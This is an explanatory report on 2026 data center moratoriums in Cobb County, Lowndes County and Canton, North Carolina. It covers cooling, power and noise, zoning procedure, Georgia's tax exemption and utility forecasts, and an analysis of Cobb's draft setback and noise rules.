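# Data center pauses in Cobb County, Lowndes County and Canton, North Carolina, from February 2026

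## What are data centers, and what does a moratorium on them do?

In February 2026 three communities in the southern United States debated whether to stop taking applications for data centers, the buildings full of computers that run artificial intelligence (AI) and most online services. On February 11 the aldermen of Canton, a North Carolina town that has lost its paper mill, voted unanimously for a 12-month moratorium on data centers, server farms and cryptocurrency mining, according to WFAE's *Canton passes a 12-month moratorium on data centers and cryptocurrency mining* (2026). On February 17 speakers at a residents' town meeting in Lowndes County, in south Georgia, asked the county commissioners for a pause, Labrada (2026) reported in Valdosta State University's student newspaper. The commissioners approved a 60-day pause in late August, according to WTXL's *Lowndes County commissioners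 approve 60-day moratorium on data center permits*. On February 24 the commissioners of Cobb County, in metro Atlanta, voted unanimously to take no new applications for up to six months on land outside the county's cities, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Cobb County temporarily pauses new data center development*.

A moratorium, or pause, stops a local government from accepting or approving applications for one kind of development until a set date. Local officials use the time to write rules. They feel they need it largely because of what data centers contain and what they take from the surrounding area.

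### What a data center contains and needs

A data center houses racks of servers, which are computers that do work for other computers, along with storage devices and network equipment. Some companies run a data center for their own use, while others rent space in a shared one, an arrangement called colocation. The largest data centers are called hyperscale. In *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a guide for the US Congress, Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) put the threshold for hyperscale at 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, but add that some cover a million square feet or more. Jones (2026), a deputy manager of Durham County, North Carolina, gives a much higher local figure in *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*, describing 200,000 square feet and up as typical.

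Data centers have existed for decades, but AI has made new ones larger, mostly because it needs so many chips. Training an AI model takes large numbers of graphics processors working in parallel. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that nearly all of the 16.3 million servers running in the country in 2018 were conventional. By 2024 the total had reached 30.9 million, and 4.2 million of those had AI chips. Manufacturers now sell the newest AI servers as whole racks that share power and cooling, and operators tend to install them in bulk. Data centers used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024, and the central forecast for 2030 is 11.8%. That forecast should be treated with some caution because it relies on chip shipment estimates that analysts have recently cut by as much as half.

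Data centers need land. One campus that developers proposed near LaGrange, Georgia, would cover more than 513 acres, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Troup County's 90-day pause on data centers* (2025). They also need a strong connection to the electricity grid, with a substation on the site and sometimes new high-voltage lines. Most operators buy electricity from the local utility. Lawson and colleagues explain that new power plants and lines usually take several years longer to build than a data center, so operators look for places with electricity to spare. A closed factory can be such a place. Canton's mill site already has gas lines, big water and sewer connections, fast internet and heavy electrical infrastructure, according to Smoky Mountain News' *A hard no to high-tech*. Data centers also need backup generators, which run for few hours a year, mostly in emergencies. Operators also test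 them, and neighbors can hear the tests.

### Two ways of getting rid of heat

Servers turn the electricity they use into heat, and they break down without cooling. Lawson and colleagues say cooling typically takes about 40% of a data center's power. Johnson and Benoit (2026), two metro Atlanta planners, put the share at about 30% in their presentation *Data Center Development from a Water Perspective*. The share depends on the cooling method, so neither figure will fit every building.

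Evaporative cooling removes a data center's heat by turning water into vapor. Chilled water or air first picks up heat in the server rooms. In large systems with cooling towers, a chiller then transfers that heat to a second stream of water, which pumps send to a tower outside. Some of the water evaporates there and carries the heat off, and the rest, now cooler, recirculates. Minerals from the evaporated water stay behind and build up with each pass, until the operator has to drain the system, usually into the public sewer, and refill it. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) puts the share of data centers' water that comes from public systems at 97%. Demand for water peaks in the hottest hours and months, often when a town has the least to spare.

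Closed-loop cooling circulates the same mix of water and glycol through a sealed circuit. The liquid absorbs heat from the servers and releases it to the outside air with the help of chillers and fans. The operator needs water only to fill the circuit and occasionally flush it, but the electricity bill is higher, and the equipment costs more and takes up more room. A designer can also connect a sealed circuit to a cooling tower that evaporates water, so a rule that requires a "closed loop" saves water only if it also covers how the heat is released.

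Developers in metro Atlanta have requested as much as 9 million gallons of water a day for evaporative cooling systems and typically 5,000 to 50,000 for closed-loop ones, according to Johnson and Benoit. At their figure of 100 gallons a day per person, the largest evaporative request would supply 90,000 people and a typical closed-loop request 50 to 500. These figures are requested amounts, not measured use. Developers have since scaled back many of the multi-million-gallon requests, and new proposals in Georgia lean toward closed-loop or similar systems, though water-intensive ones are still technically possible.

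### How a cryptocurrency mine differs

A cryptocurrency mine also fills racks with computers and draws power around the clock. But its computers repeat one kind of calculation to earn digital currency for their owner, and they have no outside users waiting for an answer. They often run on custom chips, although the Congressional Research Service notes that AI increasingly uses them too. Smith and colleagues exclude mining from their electricity totals.

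Some local codes also treat data centers and cryptocurrency mines differently. In 2023 Waynesville, in the same county as Canton, banned mining in every zoning district but still allowed data centers in commercial and industrial ones. Mines have a bad reputation in that part of North Carolina because of their noise. Neighbors of one in Cherokee County compared its low drone to a jet that never leaves, Smoky Mountain News reports.

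### Megawatts and decibels

Developers give the size of a data center in megawatts. One megawatt is a million watts, which Johnson and Benoit estimate is enough for about 650 homes. They call a 50-megawatt data center small, though it would use as much power as about 32,500 homes, and say that proposals can now exceed a gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts. In Georgia, the City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026) covers data centers of 10 megawatts or more.

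Converting megawatts to homes gives a rough guide at best. The University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* uses about 800 homes per megawatt. A bigger problem is that the megawatts in a news story are a maximum, which people measure in two ways. Smith and colleagues explain that the figure may be the load of the computers alone or the whole connection that the operator has requested from the grid, which includes cooling and a safety margin. They put average use of such connections at around 50%. A site with a 100-megawatt connection would then draw about 50 megawatts on a typical day, so the number of homes should be halved.

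Noise limits use dB(A), a measure of loudness weighted to human hearing. Each increase of 10 dB(A) means ten times the sound power, so 80 dB(A) is a hundred times as powerful as 60. The weighting discounts low-pitched sound, such as the hum of machines. On September 1, 2026, Nick Newkirk, a commissioner in Bulloch County, Georgia, put a loudspeaker in front of the other commissioners and measured 60 decibels from the back of the room. He had recorded similar levels near Colossus 2, a very large AI data center in Memphis, according to the Statesboro Herald's *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair's tiebreaker, kills proposal* (2026). A demonstration like this gives people a sense of how loud 60 decibels is, but sound fades with distance, so a noise limit means little unless the rule specifies where to measure.

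### Who decides what goes where

States give American cities and counties the power to decide what owners may build on which land. A city council makes the rules inside the city limits, and the county commission makes them for the unincorporated area, the land outside any city. A county's moratorium therefore doesn't apply inside cities. In August 2026, the city council of Statesboro, which is in Bulloch County, rezoned almost 27 acres for a data center even though the county had a moratorium. The vote was 3 to 2, with the mayor breaking the tie (Statesboro Herald, *Mayor and council approve rezoning for Burkhalter data center by 3-2 vote*, 2026).

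A zoning code has a map that assigns each parcel to a district and a text that lists what each district allows. If the text allows a use by right, the project needs no public hearing or separate vote. Staff only check the plans against the written standards. In Lowndes County, for example, a company with suitably zoned land would go to a Technical Review Committee of state and county employees, who discuss issues such as water, buffers and noise, WTXL reports.

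Older zoning codes often don't mention data centers, so officials have to treat them as the most similar use the code lists. Cobb's code dates from 1972. The county considers a data center most similar to a private utility or a warehouse, and the code allows both by right on light and heavy industrial land, according to East Cobb News' *Cobb extends data center moratorium with code changes coming*. Before the pause, the owner of an industrial parcel could therefore, in principle, have built a data center without a vote by the county commissioners.

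A special land use permit restores that vote, because elected officials grant or refuse the permit for each project after a public hearing. Atlanta requires such a permit for every data center and bans data centers near its rail stations and the Beltline, a ring of trails and parks, according to Chauveau (2025), in *Different Perspectives in Developing Policy*.

Owners can also ask for a rezoning, which moves one parcel into a different district. A text amendment changes the wording of the code, and so the rules for every parcel in a district. A county can use one amendment to define "data center", take it off the by-right list and require a special permit. It can also require a setback (how far the building must stand from the property line) and a buffer (a strip that must stay planted or natural). The Town of Hillsborough, in North Carolina, plans to list data centers and cryptocurrency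 mines as separate uses.

Amendments are slow. DeKalb County, next to Atlanta, sent its draft to five community councils in August 2025. Two recommended denial and three wanted to defer it. The planning commission deferred it in September and approved it in November, and it came before the county commissioners in January 2026 (DeKalb County, 2026).

### From first vote to expiry

Without a moratorium, developers could file under the old rules during those months. For this reason, local governments often start with a short pause. Walker County (2026), in northwest Georgia, first stopped applications for 30 days, scheduled a public hearing within that time, and planned to add up to 180 days afterwards. Canton scheduled its hearing before the pause. Its board adopted *A Resolution Calling for a Public Hearing on a Proposed Moratorium Ordinance* (Town of Canton, 2026) on January 22, and the clerk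 had to publish notice at least ten days before the February 11 hearing.

The resolution or ordinance then lists what is paused. DeKalb County's (2025) broad version covers special land use permits, rezonings, land disturbance permits, building permits, business licenses and certificates of occupancy. Existing data centers usually keep operating. Projects that already have approvals also continue, at least in Charlotte, North Carolina, where City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says residents may still see construction during the pause.

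Charlotte's pause was originally set to last 150 days, from June 8 to November 5, 2026. Staff were to spend the first 75 days studying the effects of data centers and the rules in other places, and the other 75 proposing changes to the city code. The council held a hearing on October 12 and two weeks later extended the pause to as late as October 18, 2027, so the five-month pause may now last sixteen months. Durham County allowed more time from the start. Jones expects a draft by December 2026, a recommendation from the planning commission in early 2027 and new rules by May.

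Thompson Hine's *Freeze Study Regulate Repeat* (2026), a law firm's overview of Georgia, cites a count of 34 counties and 23 cities that had drafted data center language for their codes by early June 2026. Drafting sometimes continues after rules are adopted. The commissioners of Athens-Clarke County, Georgia, adopted their text amendments on April 7, 2026, and immediately asked the planning commission to draft more, including some on energy and water plans, according to Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

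If the new rules are late, officials can extend the pause, as Cobb's did in August 2026, to February 24, 2027. Dougherty County's extension, described in *County Extends Review Period for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026), lasts up to 180 days but ends sooner if new zoning rules take effect. If a pause expires before new rules are in place, the old code still applies. Cobb's old code doesn't mention data centers, and warehouses are the nearest match.

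Unlike a moratorium, a permanent ban amends the zoning code to remove the use from every district, and it lasts until a later board repeals it. Waynesville banned mining this way. Bulloch County's commissioners rejected such a ban on data centers, 4 to 3, at the September meeting where Newkirk set up the loudspeaker, but their moratorium stayed in place, with an end date of December 31. Durham County's board also considered an outright ban, but it worried about driving away companies that need smaller data centers and chose a nine-month pause that exempts anything under 100,000 square feet. Canton's aldermen can lift their moratorium at any time, and town staff have the year to write more lasting rules.

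## Why are so many data centers planned in Georgia?

In the first half of 2026, the Atlanta area had more data center capacity under construction than any other major North American market. Northern Virginia, the previous leader, still has the most in operation. CBRE (2026), a real estate firm that tracks the industry, counted 1,803 megawatts in operation in the Atlanta area in mid-2026. Six months earlier, the area had 1,459 megawatts, according to CBRE's *Atlanta Emerges as One of North America’s Fastest Growing Data Center Hubs* (2026). Another 2,882 megawatts are under construction, according to WSB-TV's *Atlanta now leads North America in data center construction, report says* (2026). When those data centers open, the area will have 2.6 times its present capacity.

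Tenants have committed in advance to about 80% of the new data center space, and only 1.6% of existing space is vacant, compared with around 25% of the region's offices, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta surpasses Northern Virginia to lead US in data center construction* (2026).

The real total is higher because CBRE mostly counts rental space and usually omits buildings that companies own and occupy. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) puts the computers on one Microsoft campus in Fayetteville, south of Atlanta, at 636 megawatts, about a third of CBRE's figure for the whole market.

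### How much of the proposed total is speculative

Developers have announced far more data centers in Georgia than they are building. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a University of Georgia study for the state's auditors, counted 63 active data centers, 35 under construction and 249 announced.

Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility, keeps a list of big projects that might need its electricity. At the end of March 2026, their potential demand totaled 76,200 megawatts through the mid-2030s, according to Georgia Power's *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026). That is more than four times the peak demand of all the utility's customers in the summer of 2024. The projects are spread across the utility's whole territory and include some factories, but they are mostly data centers.

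Customers had committed to only 12,400 megawatts of this, or 16%, and projects that had broken ground made up 8,500 megawatts. The rest is speculative. Even the committed part isn't entirely firm, because Georgia Power counts formal requests for service as well as signed contracts. Of the 31 committed customers, 26 are data centers.

Projects also join and leave the list quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, projects totaling 14.3 gigawatts left and 6.8 gigawatts joined, Utility Dive reported. In the first quarter of 2026, 12.6 gigawatts joined and 2.9 left. The list's total is therefore a poor guide to how much will be built in Georgia, though the committed projects alone would be a very large addition to the grid.

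### What draws developers

Developers want sites that are large, affordable and near fiber-optic cables, which carry data between a data center and its users. Georgia has such sites, according to *Georgia Surpasses Northern Virginia in Data Center Leasing*, an overview by the law firm McGuireWoods. CBRE also lists the state's tax incentives, construction workforce, supply chain and low operating costs as advantages.

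Some of the growth results from earlier growth. Justice and Shepherd point out that markets such as Northern Virginia grew rapidly once they had skilled workers and suppliers, and Atlanta now has them too. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that T5, an Atlanta data center company, took in $87 million from construction in 2021 and nearly $1.7 billion in 2025.

Electricity probably matters most at the moment. Mike Lash, an executive at CBRE, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that power was the only thing limiting construction. Georgia Power has been willing to build a lot of new supply, but power lines are a bottleneck in some parts of the state. Several developers have therefore announced large campuses in South Georgia, which includes Lowndes County, and in other rural areas. According to WSB-TV, CBRE attributes this partly to better access to transmission lines and partly to easier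 local approval.

### The sales-tax exemption

Since 2018, Georgia has exempted qualifying data centers from state and local sales tax on servers, related equipment and some construction materials. To qualify in a county of more than 50,000 people, such as Cobb or Lowndes, a company must invest at least $250 million and create 25 jobs. In counties of 30,000 to 50,000 people, the minimum is $75 million and 10 jobs, and in smaller counties it is $25 million and five jobs. The legislature eased the rural thresholds in 2022. The exemption expires at the end of 2031, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), though Justice and Shepherd give 2033.

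Estimates of what Georgia's sales tax breaks for data centers cost differ widely, mostly because they count different things. Justice and Shepherd estimate that the state gave up $474 million in the 2025 fiscal year and will give up $867 million in 2030. The governor's budget office estimates a cost of $2.5 billion for fiscal 2026, after predicting $327 million eight months earlier, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). The $2.5 billion includes lost local taxes and a separate exemption for bulk purchases of computer equipment. Fulton County (2026) estimates that counties and cities will lose $1.1 billion in 2026.

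Justice and Shepherd estimate that the tax exemption accounts for 30% of data center construction in Georgia since 2022, and that the other 70% would have happened anyway. They built a statistical model using state records on 34 data centers that had claimed or applied for the exemption, along with a national database of existing and planned sites, and they allowed for the tax breaks that neighboring states offer. An earlier study for the state, in 2022, had assumed that 90% was due to the exemption, based on a Virginia study, because Georgia had almost no data of its own at the time.

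The new figure is much better grounded, but it is still one model's estimate, and Justice and Shepherd acknowledge that no model can include every factor in a company's decision. If the estimate is right, and the benefit was spread proportionally across projects, then about $332 million of the $474 million went to projects that would have come to Georgia without it.

The projects that the exemption attracted returned about $42 million in state taxes in fiscal 2025, or 9 cents for each dollar the state gave up. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), a summary of the study, also credits the exemption with more than $1.2 billion of value in the wider economy that year, 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 jobs in operations. Most of that value comes from construction, so it depends on new projects continuing to arrive. The auditors corrected the summary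 in January 2026 because the first version overstated the jobs and the payback, according to GPB's *Error in state auditors' data center review inflated job production* (2026).

Justice and Shepherd also warn that repealing the exemption could deter companies planning to build campuses over many years. But their estimate suggests that most developers would still come to Georgia without it, so repeal would save the state money but do little to relieve the counties.

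Counties also have a financial reason to approve data centers. The state and local governments lose sales tax, but the county where a data center is built can collect property tax on it. The auditors describe a typical three-building complex in metro Atlanta, worth more than $2 billion, that would owe $33.6 million a year in property tax before local tax breaks of $5.9 million. Those breaks may also be unnecessary. Fulton County's commissioners, who opposed them in August 2026, noted that developers had indicated that local incentives don't decide where they build.

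### How Georgia Power plans for new demand

Georgia Power needs approval from the Georgia Public Service Commission to build power plants and bill its customers for them. The commission's five elected members regulate the utility's rates and profits, but they have no say over where data centers go or whether a developer can build one.

Every three years, Georgia Power submits a forecast of demand and a plan for meeting it. After the commission decides how much new supply to allow, the utility collects bids for power plants and batteries and asks the commission to certify specific projects. Once a project is certified, the commission cannot easily refuse later to let the utility charge customers for it.

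The utility's forecast has two parts. For ordinary growth in homes and businesses, the utility projects forward from past use. It has little history for large-load customers, meaning very big users such as data centers, so it uses a model that takes each project's announced electricity demand and discounts it for the chance that the project will shrink, be delayed or never be built. The model covers commercial projects above 115 megawatts and industrial projects above 45 megawatts.

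Data centers have sharply increased the utility's forecasts of how much power it will need. In 2022 it expected to need only 400 megawatts of additional supply over seven years, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *2025 Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025). The estimate rose to 6,600 megawatts by 2023 and 8,500 by 2025. In the forecast behind the utility's latest request, summer peak demand rises 56%, from 17,288 megawatts in 2025 to 26,979 in 2031.

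In their July 2025 agreement on the three-year plan, Georgia Power and the commission's staff conceded that the forecast depended mostly on one type of customer, for which they had little historical data, Capitol Beat reported. The commission approved at least 6,000 megawatts of new supply for 2029 to 2031, and up to 8,500 if the utility could show the need. At the end of July, Georgia Power asked the commission to certify 9,885 megawatts.

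### The dispute over the forecast

The commission's own staff made the most detailed criticism. In *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, Trokey, Drugan and Pol (2025) argued that Georgia Power was likely to overestimate demand and buy too much capacity. The utility had already lowered its near-term forecasts several times, and its latest forecast for the winter of 2027 was more than 1,000 megawatts below its 2023 forecast. Data centers were using less power than the model predicted, and some had canceled. The staff reasoned that if the utility's forecast was too high two years ahead, its forecast for 2031 was probably too high as well.

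Trokey and colleagues were also worried about who would pay. In January 2025 the commission had adopted rules that let Georgia Power charge large customers a minimum bill and penalize them for leaving early. But contracts under those rules supported only about 1,900 megawatts of the request. Many other customers had signed in 2023 and 2024 on terms that let them leave without penalty, and some expected customers hadn't signed anything. Trokey and colleagues recommended certifying only what signed contracts supported, about a third of the request. They said that if the commission certified more, Georgia Power should have to wait for the new demand to appear before recovering any costs.

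A Georgia Power spokesperson replied in Now Habersham's *Georgia Power’s data center-driven energy expansion plan faces final hearings* that the new capacity wasn't only for data centers and would also replace expiring supply contracts and provide a reserve. The utility also argued that the staff's approach would make it harder to sign up new customers. That argument has some merit, since a data center developer is unlikely to commit to a site without some assurance of power. But it doesn't settle who should bear the risk if the customers don't come.

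The staff and the utility then struck a deal, and on December 19, 2025, the commission voted 5 to 0 to approve all 9,885 megawatts. Georgia Power agreed to cover any shortfall in revenue from the new customers in 2029, 2030 and 2031. If the customers don't sign, the commission will have "ample time to alter or reverse certification", according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with the staff's warning five weeks earlier that certification would severely limit the commission's options. The guarantee is also short compared with the life of a power plant. Construction will cost $16.3 billion, but with interest and the utility's profit, customers will pay $50 billion to $60 billion over several decades, according to staff estimates reported by Fortune (2025). The division of that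 cost among customers and the effect on household bills are still in dispute.

Events since the vote have mostly supported the utility's forecast. In July 2026, executives at Southern Company, which owns Georgia Power, told investors that customers had already claimed more than all of the new capacity, according to Swartz (2026), in *Southern Company’s data center pipeline keeps filling up*. A single contract with OpenAI, for a data center near Savannah, put the company about a gigawatt over what the commission had approved, Utility Dive reported. The contract is for 3,210 megawatts, according to Georgia Power's *Executed Large Load Contract Filing* (2026). The fear that nobody would sign looks much weaker now than it did in November 2025.

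The amount of power customers sign up for differs from what they use, though. In mid-2026 Southern had just over 1.2 gigawatts of data center demand on its entire system, which also covers parts of Alabama and Mississippi. Data centers' electricity use was growing by about 50% a year. If that pace held for five years, demand would reach about 9 gigawatts, roughly what Georgia Power is planning for. So the forecast isn't absurd, but it depends on the present boom lasting into the next decade.

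### Voters change the commission

Republicans had held every seat on Georgia's Public Service Commission since 2006 (Sanders, 2026, *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*). In November 2025, two Democrats, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, unseated Republican incumbents in an election where the main issue was the cost of electricity. The commission had approved six rate increases in three years, which added $43 a month to the average household's bill (Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*).

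The environmental group NRDC criticized the December vote on new power plants, noting that it took place a few days before Hubbard and Johnson took office. Opponents asked the commission to reconsider in February 2026. Georgia Power's lawyers said the opponents wanted a second chance to argue the case, and the commission's staff also advised against reopening it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power, environmental groups clash over challenge to data center expansion* (2026). Hubbard and Johnson voted to reopen the case, but the three remaining Republicans outvoted them.

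On November 3, 2026, Hubbard won a full term and another Democrat, Shelia Edwards, won an open seat, giving their party a three-to-two majority. Georgia also elected a Democratic governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had campaigned on a temporary statewide moratorium on data centers, according to *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings* (Swartz, 2026). The new commissioners will be able to scrutinize future contracts and power plants. Undoing the 2025 certification would be much harder, for the reasons the staff gave.

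### What the legislature did in 2026

Cobb County officials said they were waiting to see what state lawmakers would do in the session that began in January 2026. Lawmakers introduced many data center bills, including some for moratoriums on new development. They adjourned in early April without passing any of the measures that consumer advocates considered necessary, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers leave data center tax breaks intact, punt on energy costs* (2026).

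Senate Bill 34, as written by its sponsor, Republican senator Chuck Hufstetler, would have barred Georgia Power from charging residential customers for any cost of serving data centers. The utility and the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, opposed it. A committee replaced the text with milder wording from House Bill 1063, which would have set requirements for contracts between utilities and data centers. On February 26, Hufstetler tried to restore the original on the Senate floor and seemed to have the votes, but the Senate abruptly adjourned, Georgia Recorder (2026) reported. The bill never got a vote, and House Bill 1063 passed the House but died in the Senate.

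The disagreement was largely about whether the commission's 2025 rules already protect households. Matt Brass, another Republican senator, wanted to write a version of the rules into law and argued that this would keep ratepayers from paying data centers' costs, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Georgia lawmakers move to wind down perks for data centers*. Hufstetler thought the rules didn't cover all of those costs. The staff's testimony supports him at least in part, since the rules don't apply to contracts customers signed in 2023 and 2024.

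Several other bills took aim at the sales-tax exemption:

| Bill | What it would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 408 | End the exemption on January 1, 2027 | No vote in the Senate |
| SB 410 | End it for new data centers and phase it out for existing ones | Passed the Senate, died in the House |
| SB 436 | Stop issuing new exemption certificates from July 2026 through June 2027 | Failed |
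| SB 476 | Cut income taxes and end the exemption to cover part of the cost | Passed the Senate 32 to 18, but the exemption survived |

Alston & Bird described the terms of SB 408 and SB 436. Inside Climate News' *Bills to Protect Ratepayers From Data Centers Fail in Georgia Legislature* reported what happened to SB 408 and SB 410, and Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Senate Votes to Slash Income Tax, End Data Center Breaks* (2026) reported the Senate vote on SB 476.

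The House kept the tax break for data centers even as it agreed to repeal several others to pay for an income tax cut, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push*. In 2024, both chambers had passed a bill to freeze new exemptions. Governor Brian Kemp vetoed it, saying companies had already made plans around the tax break, according to ABC News' *Georgia lawmakers vowed to restrain tax breaks*.

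Metro Atlanta counties had started pausing data center applications on their own a year before the session ended. Douglas County paused them for 90 days in March 2025 and Coweta County for 180 days in May, according to Metro Atlanta CEO's *$17B Data Center Proposal in Coweta County is Latest to Prompt Moratorium* (2025). DeKalb County followed later that year.

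## What did Cobb County pause, and what rules has it drafted?

Cobb County's commissioners voted on February 24, 2026, to pause data center applications. No company had formally proposed a data center in the unincorporated part of the county by then, and none had by August, according to East Cobb News. The commissioners said they were acting partly because developers were building and planning many data centers elsewhere in metro Atlanta.

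The unanimous vote stopped the county from accepting new rezoning and permit applications for data centers over a 180-day period, according to 95.5 WSB's *Cobb County approves temporary ban on new data centers*. Cobb had to stop both because a developer could start with either. A landowner in one of the county's two industrial districts needed only permits, because the county's 1972 code allowed data centers there by right. Landowners elsewhere would probably have had to request industrial zoning first.

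The commissioners could already refuse a rezoning, so the main gap in their control over data centers was land already zoned industrial. Rezonings could also have added to that land, because an owner who won industrial zoning for a warehouse could have built a data center there instead, unless the commissioners had attached conditions.

In the draft resolution, which WSB-TV (2026) reported on before the vote, the commissioners listed noise, poor air quality from cooling systems and backup generators, ugly buildings, and heavy demands on power and water utilities. These were potential risks, since unincorporated Cobb had no project to examine. The commissioners asked staff to review the county's development rules and permit requirements and propose changes to protect neighboring properties and infrastructure. The pause could end before 180 days if county officials thought they had fixed the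 code.

### The extension to February 2027

Staff needed more time than that. In early August, Jessica Guinn, director of the county's Community Development Agency, briefed the commissioners at a work session. In a written summary quoted in East Cobb News' *Cobb to get data center update as moratorium expires*, she repeated the concerns from February but singled out large campuses as the main threat to power and water supplies. She also said proper screening could prevent the visual harm.

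Guinn's agency already had draft rules in a proposed Unified Development Code, a broader rewrite of the county's rules that listed data centers as a separate use and included standards for them. On August 11 the commissioners voted to extend the pause by 180 days, according to WSB-TV's *Cobb County commission extends data center moratorium 180 days* (2026). East Cobb News gives the new end date as February 24, 2027, exactly one year after the first vote.

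The agency gave no timetable for new rules at that point, but it distributed a draft less than four weeks later, on September 4. The draft, Cobb County's *2026 Code Amendments* (2026), changes the existing zoning chapter, so the commissioners could adopt data center rules without first agreeing on a new development code.

### What would count as a data center

The county would define a data center as a facility with one or more large computer systems that store and process data for users elsewhere. The rules would apply if the facility is larger than 30,000 square feet or uses more than 3 megawatts, so a developer couldn't avoid them by packing a lot of computing into a small building. Three megawatts would supply about 1,950 homes, based on the figure of 650 homes per megawatt that two metro Atlanta planners use.

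An ordinary office server room or a small commercial data center would fall below both thresholds. The county would presumably still treat the small data center as a warehouse or utility and allow it by right on industrial land.

The data center definition doesn't mention cryptocurrency mines, and a mine's computers mostly work for their owner, with no off-site users in the usual sense. A mining company could therefore argue that the data center rules don't apply to it, however much electricity it uses. The county could settle the question by naming mines in the definition or listing them separately.

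### A vote on every project

Data centers above the thresholds would need a special land use permit, available only in the light industrial and heavy industrial districts. The old code allows them by right in those same two districts, so the draft opens no new land to them. It would add a public hearing and a commissioners' vote on each project, neither of which the old code requires there.

The most important change in the draft is probably that the commissioners would have to approve the height of every structure, the outside of the building and the buffer beside homes. The numerical standards are minimums, so a developer could meet all of them and still not know whether the project would get its permit.

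### How much building fits on a lot

The lot would have to be between 5 and 30 acres. The floor area ratio, which is the total floor area on all stories divided by the area of the lot, couldn't exceed 0.75. No structure could be taller than 50 feet, including generators, water towers and cooling equipment.

The building would have to stand at least 300 feet from a property line shared with homes, schools, daycares, churches or parks, and the 200 feet nearest the line would have to remain a natural buffer. Next to other uses, the setback would be only 50 feet, but Cobb County would also require a buffer of "100", presumably feet, though the draft omits the unit. The building would have to stand behind that buffer, since it is wider than the setback. The setbacks also apply to generators and cooling equipment, so an operator couldn't put noisy machines in the setback between the building and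 the neighbors.

An example shows how much these distances matter on a small lot. The arithmetic is the author's, not the county's. A square lot of 5 acres has sides of about 467 feet. Suppose there are homes on one side and other uses on the remaining three. From front to back, the owner loses 300 feet on the side with homes and 100 feet on the opposite side, which leaves 67 feet. From left to right, two 100-foot buffers leave 267 feet. All the buildings and machines would have to fit in a strip of 67 by 267 feet, or about 17,800 square feet. The same calculation for larger square lots gives very different results:

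| | 5 acres | 10 acres | 30 acres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each side | 467 feet | 660 feet | 1,143 feet |
| Space for buildings and equipment | 67 by 267 feet | 260 by 460 feet | 743 by 943 feet |
| Share of the lot | 8% | 27% | 54% |
| Maximum total floor area | 163,350 square feet | 326,700 square feet | 980,100 square feet |
| Stories needed to reach that maximum | 9.2 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

On 5 acres, the floor area ratio hardly matters, because a building would need more than nine stories to reach the maximum, and nine stories won't fit in 50 feet. A single-story building that filled the whole strip wouldn't reach the 30,000-square-foot threshold, so it would count as a data center only if it used more than 3 megawatts. Generators and cooling equipment would also take up some of the strip. Parking, driveways and stormwater ponds could go in the 100 feet between the natural buffer and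 the building line on the side with homes.

The space left for building also depends on the lot's shape. A 5-acre lot that is 300 feet wide and 726 feet deep, with homes at one narrow end, would have a buildable area of 100 by 326 feet, almost twice as much as the square lot. With homes on two opposite sides, those two setbacks alone take up 600 feet, so a square lot would need more than 8.3 acres to have room for any building. The calculation treats a side that faces a road like any other nonresidential side, though the draft is unclear on this point.

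On 30 acres, the owner could reach the floor area limit with a two-story building and have space left over. So the rules favor large buildings on large industrial lots with few homes nearby, and they nearly exclude small data centers near houses. The county may intend this, since distance protects neighbors from noise. But the 5-acre minimum makes the draft look more open to small projects than it is.

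The 30-acre maximum excludes the big campuses that Guinn was most worried about. The campus proposed near LaGrange, at more than 513 acres, is over 17 times the limit. A single 980,000-square-foot building would still be a very big data center, almost five times the 200,000 square feet that a Durham County official gives as the low end for hyperscale data centers.

The county also sets no minimum distance between data centers. A developer with a large industrial tract could perhaps divide it into lots of 30 acres or less and apply for a permit on each. The data center standards don't expressly prohibit this, though the buffers would use up some of the land and the commissioners could refuse any of the permits.

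### Noise, light and appearance

The draft rules would limit noise at the property line to 65 dB(A) between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. and 55 dB(A) overnight, which is a tenth of the sound power allowed during the day. For a rough comparison, a Bulloch County commissioner played 60 decibels of sound to colleagues over a loudspeaker, a level that would exceed only Cobb's overnight limit.

With the 300-foot setback, the rule is fairly lenient for a single machine. In open ground, sound from one machine drops by about 20 decibels when the distance grows tenfold. A cooling unit that produces 85 dB(A) at 30 feet would therefore produce about 65 at a property line 300 feet away, just within the daytime limit. To run it at night, the operator would have to make it 10 decibels quieter with enclosures or barriers. Ten identical machines are 10 decibels louder than one, so a large data center would need much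 quieter equipment or more distance.

The noise limits apply only where the site adjoins land used or zoned for homes. A church or daycare on commercial land would be covered by the 300-foot setback but not by the noise limits. The limits are in dB(A), which gives little weight to low-pitched hum.

The draft's noise limits apply to backup generators even during a power outage. If the grid failed at 2 a.m., an operator might have to run all its generators at once and still keep the noise under 55 dB(A) at the nearest homes. This could be the hardest standard in the draft to meet. Operators could run routine generator tests only on weekdays between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., when fewer neighbors are at home or asleep.

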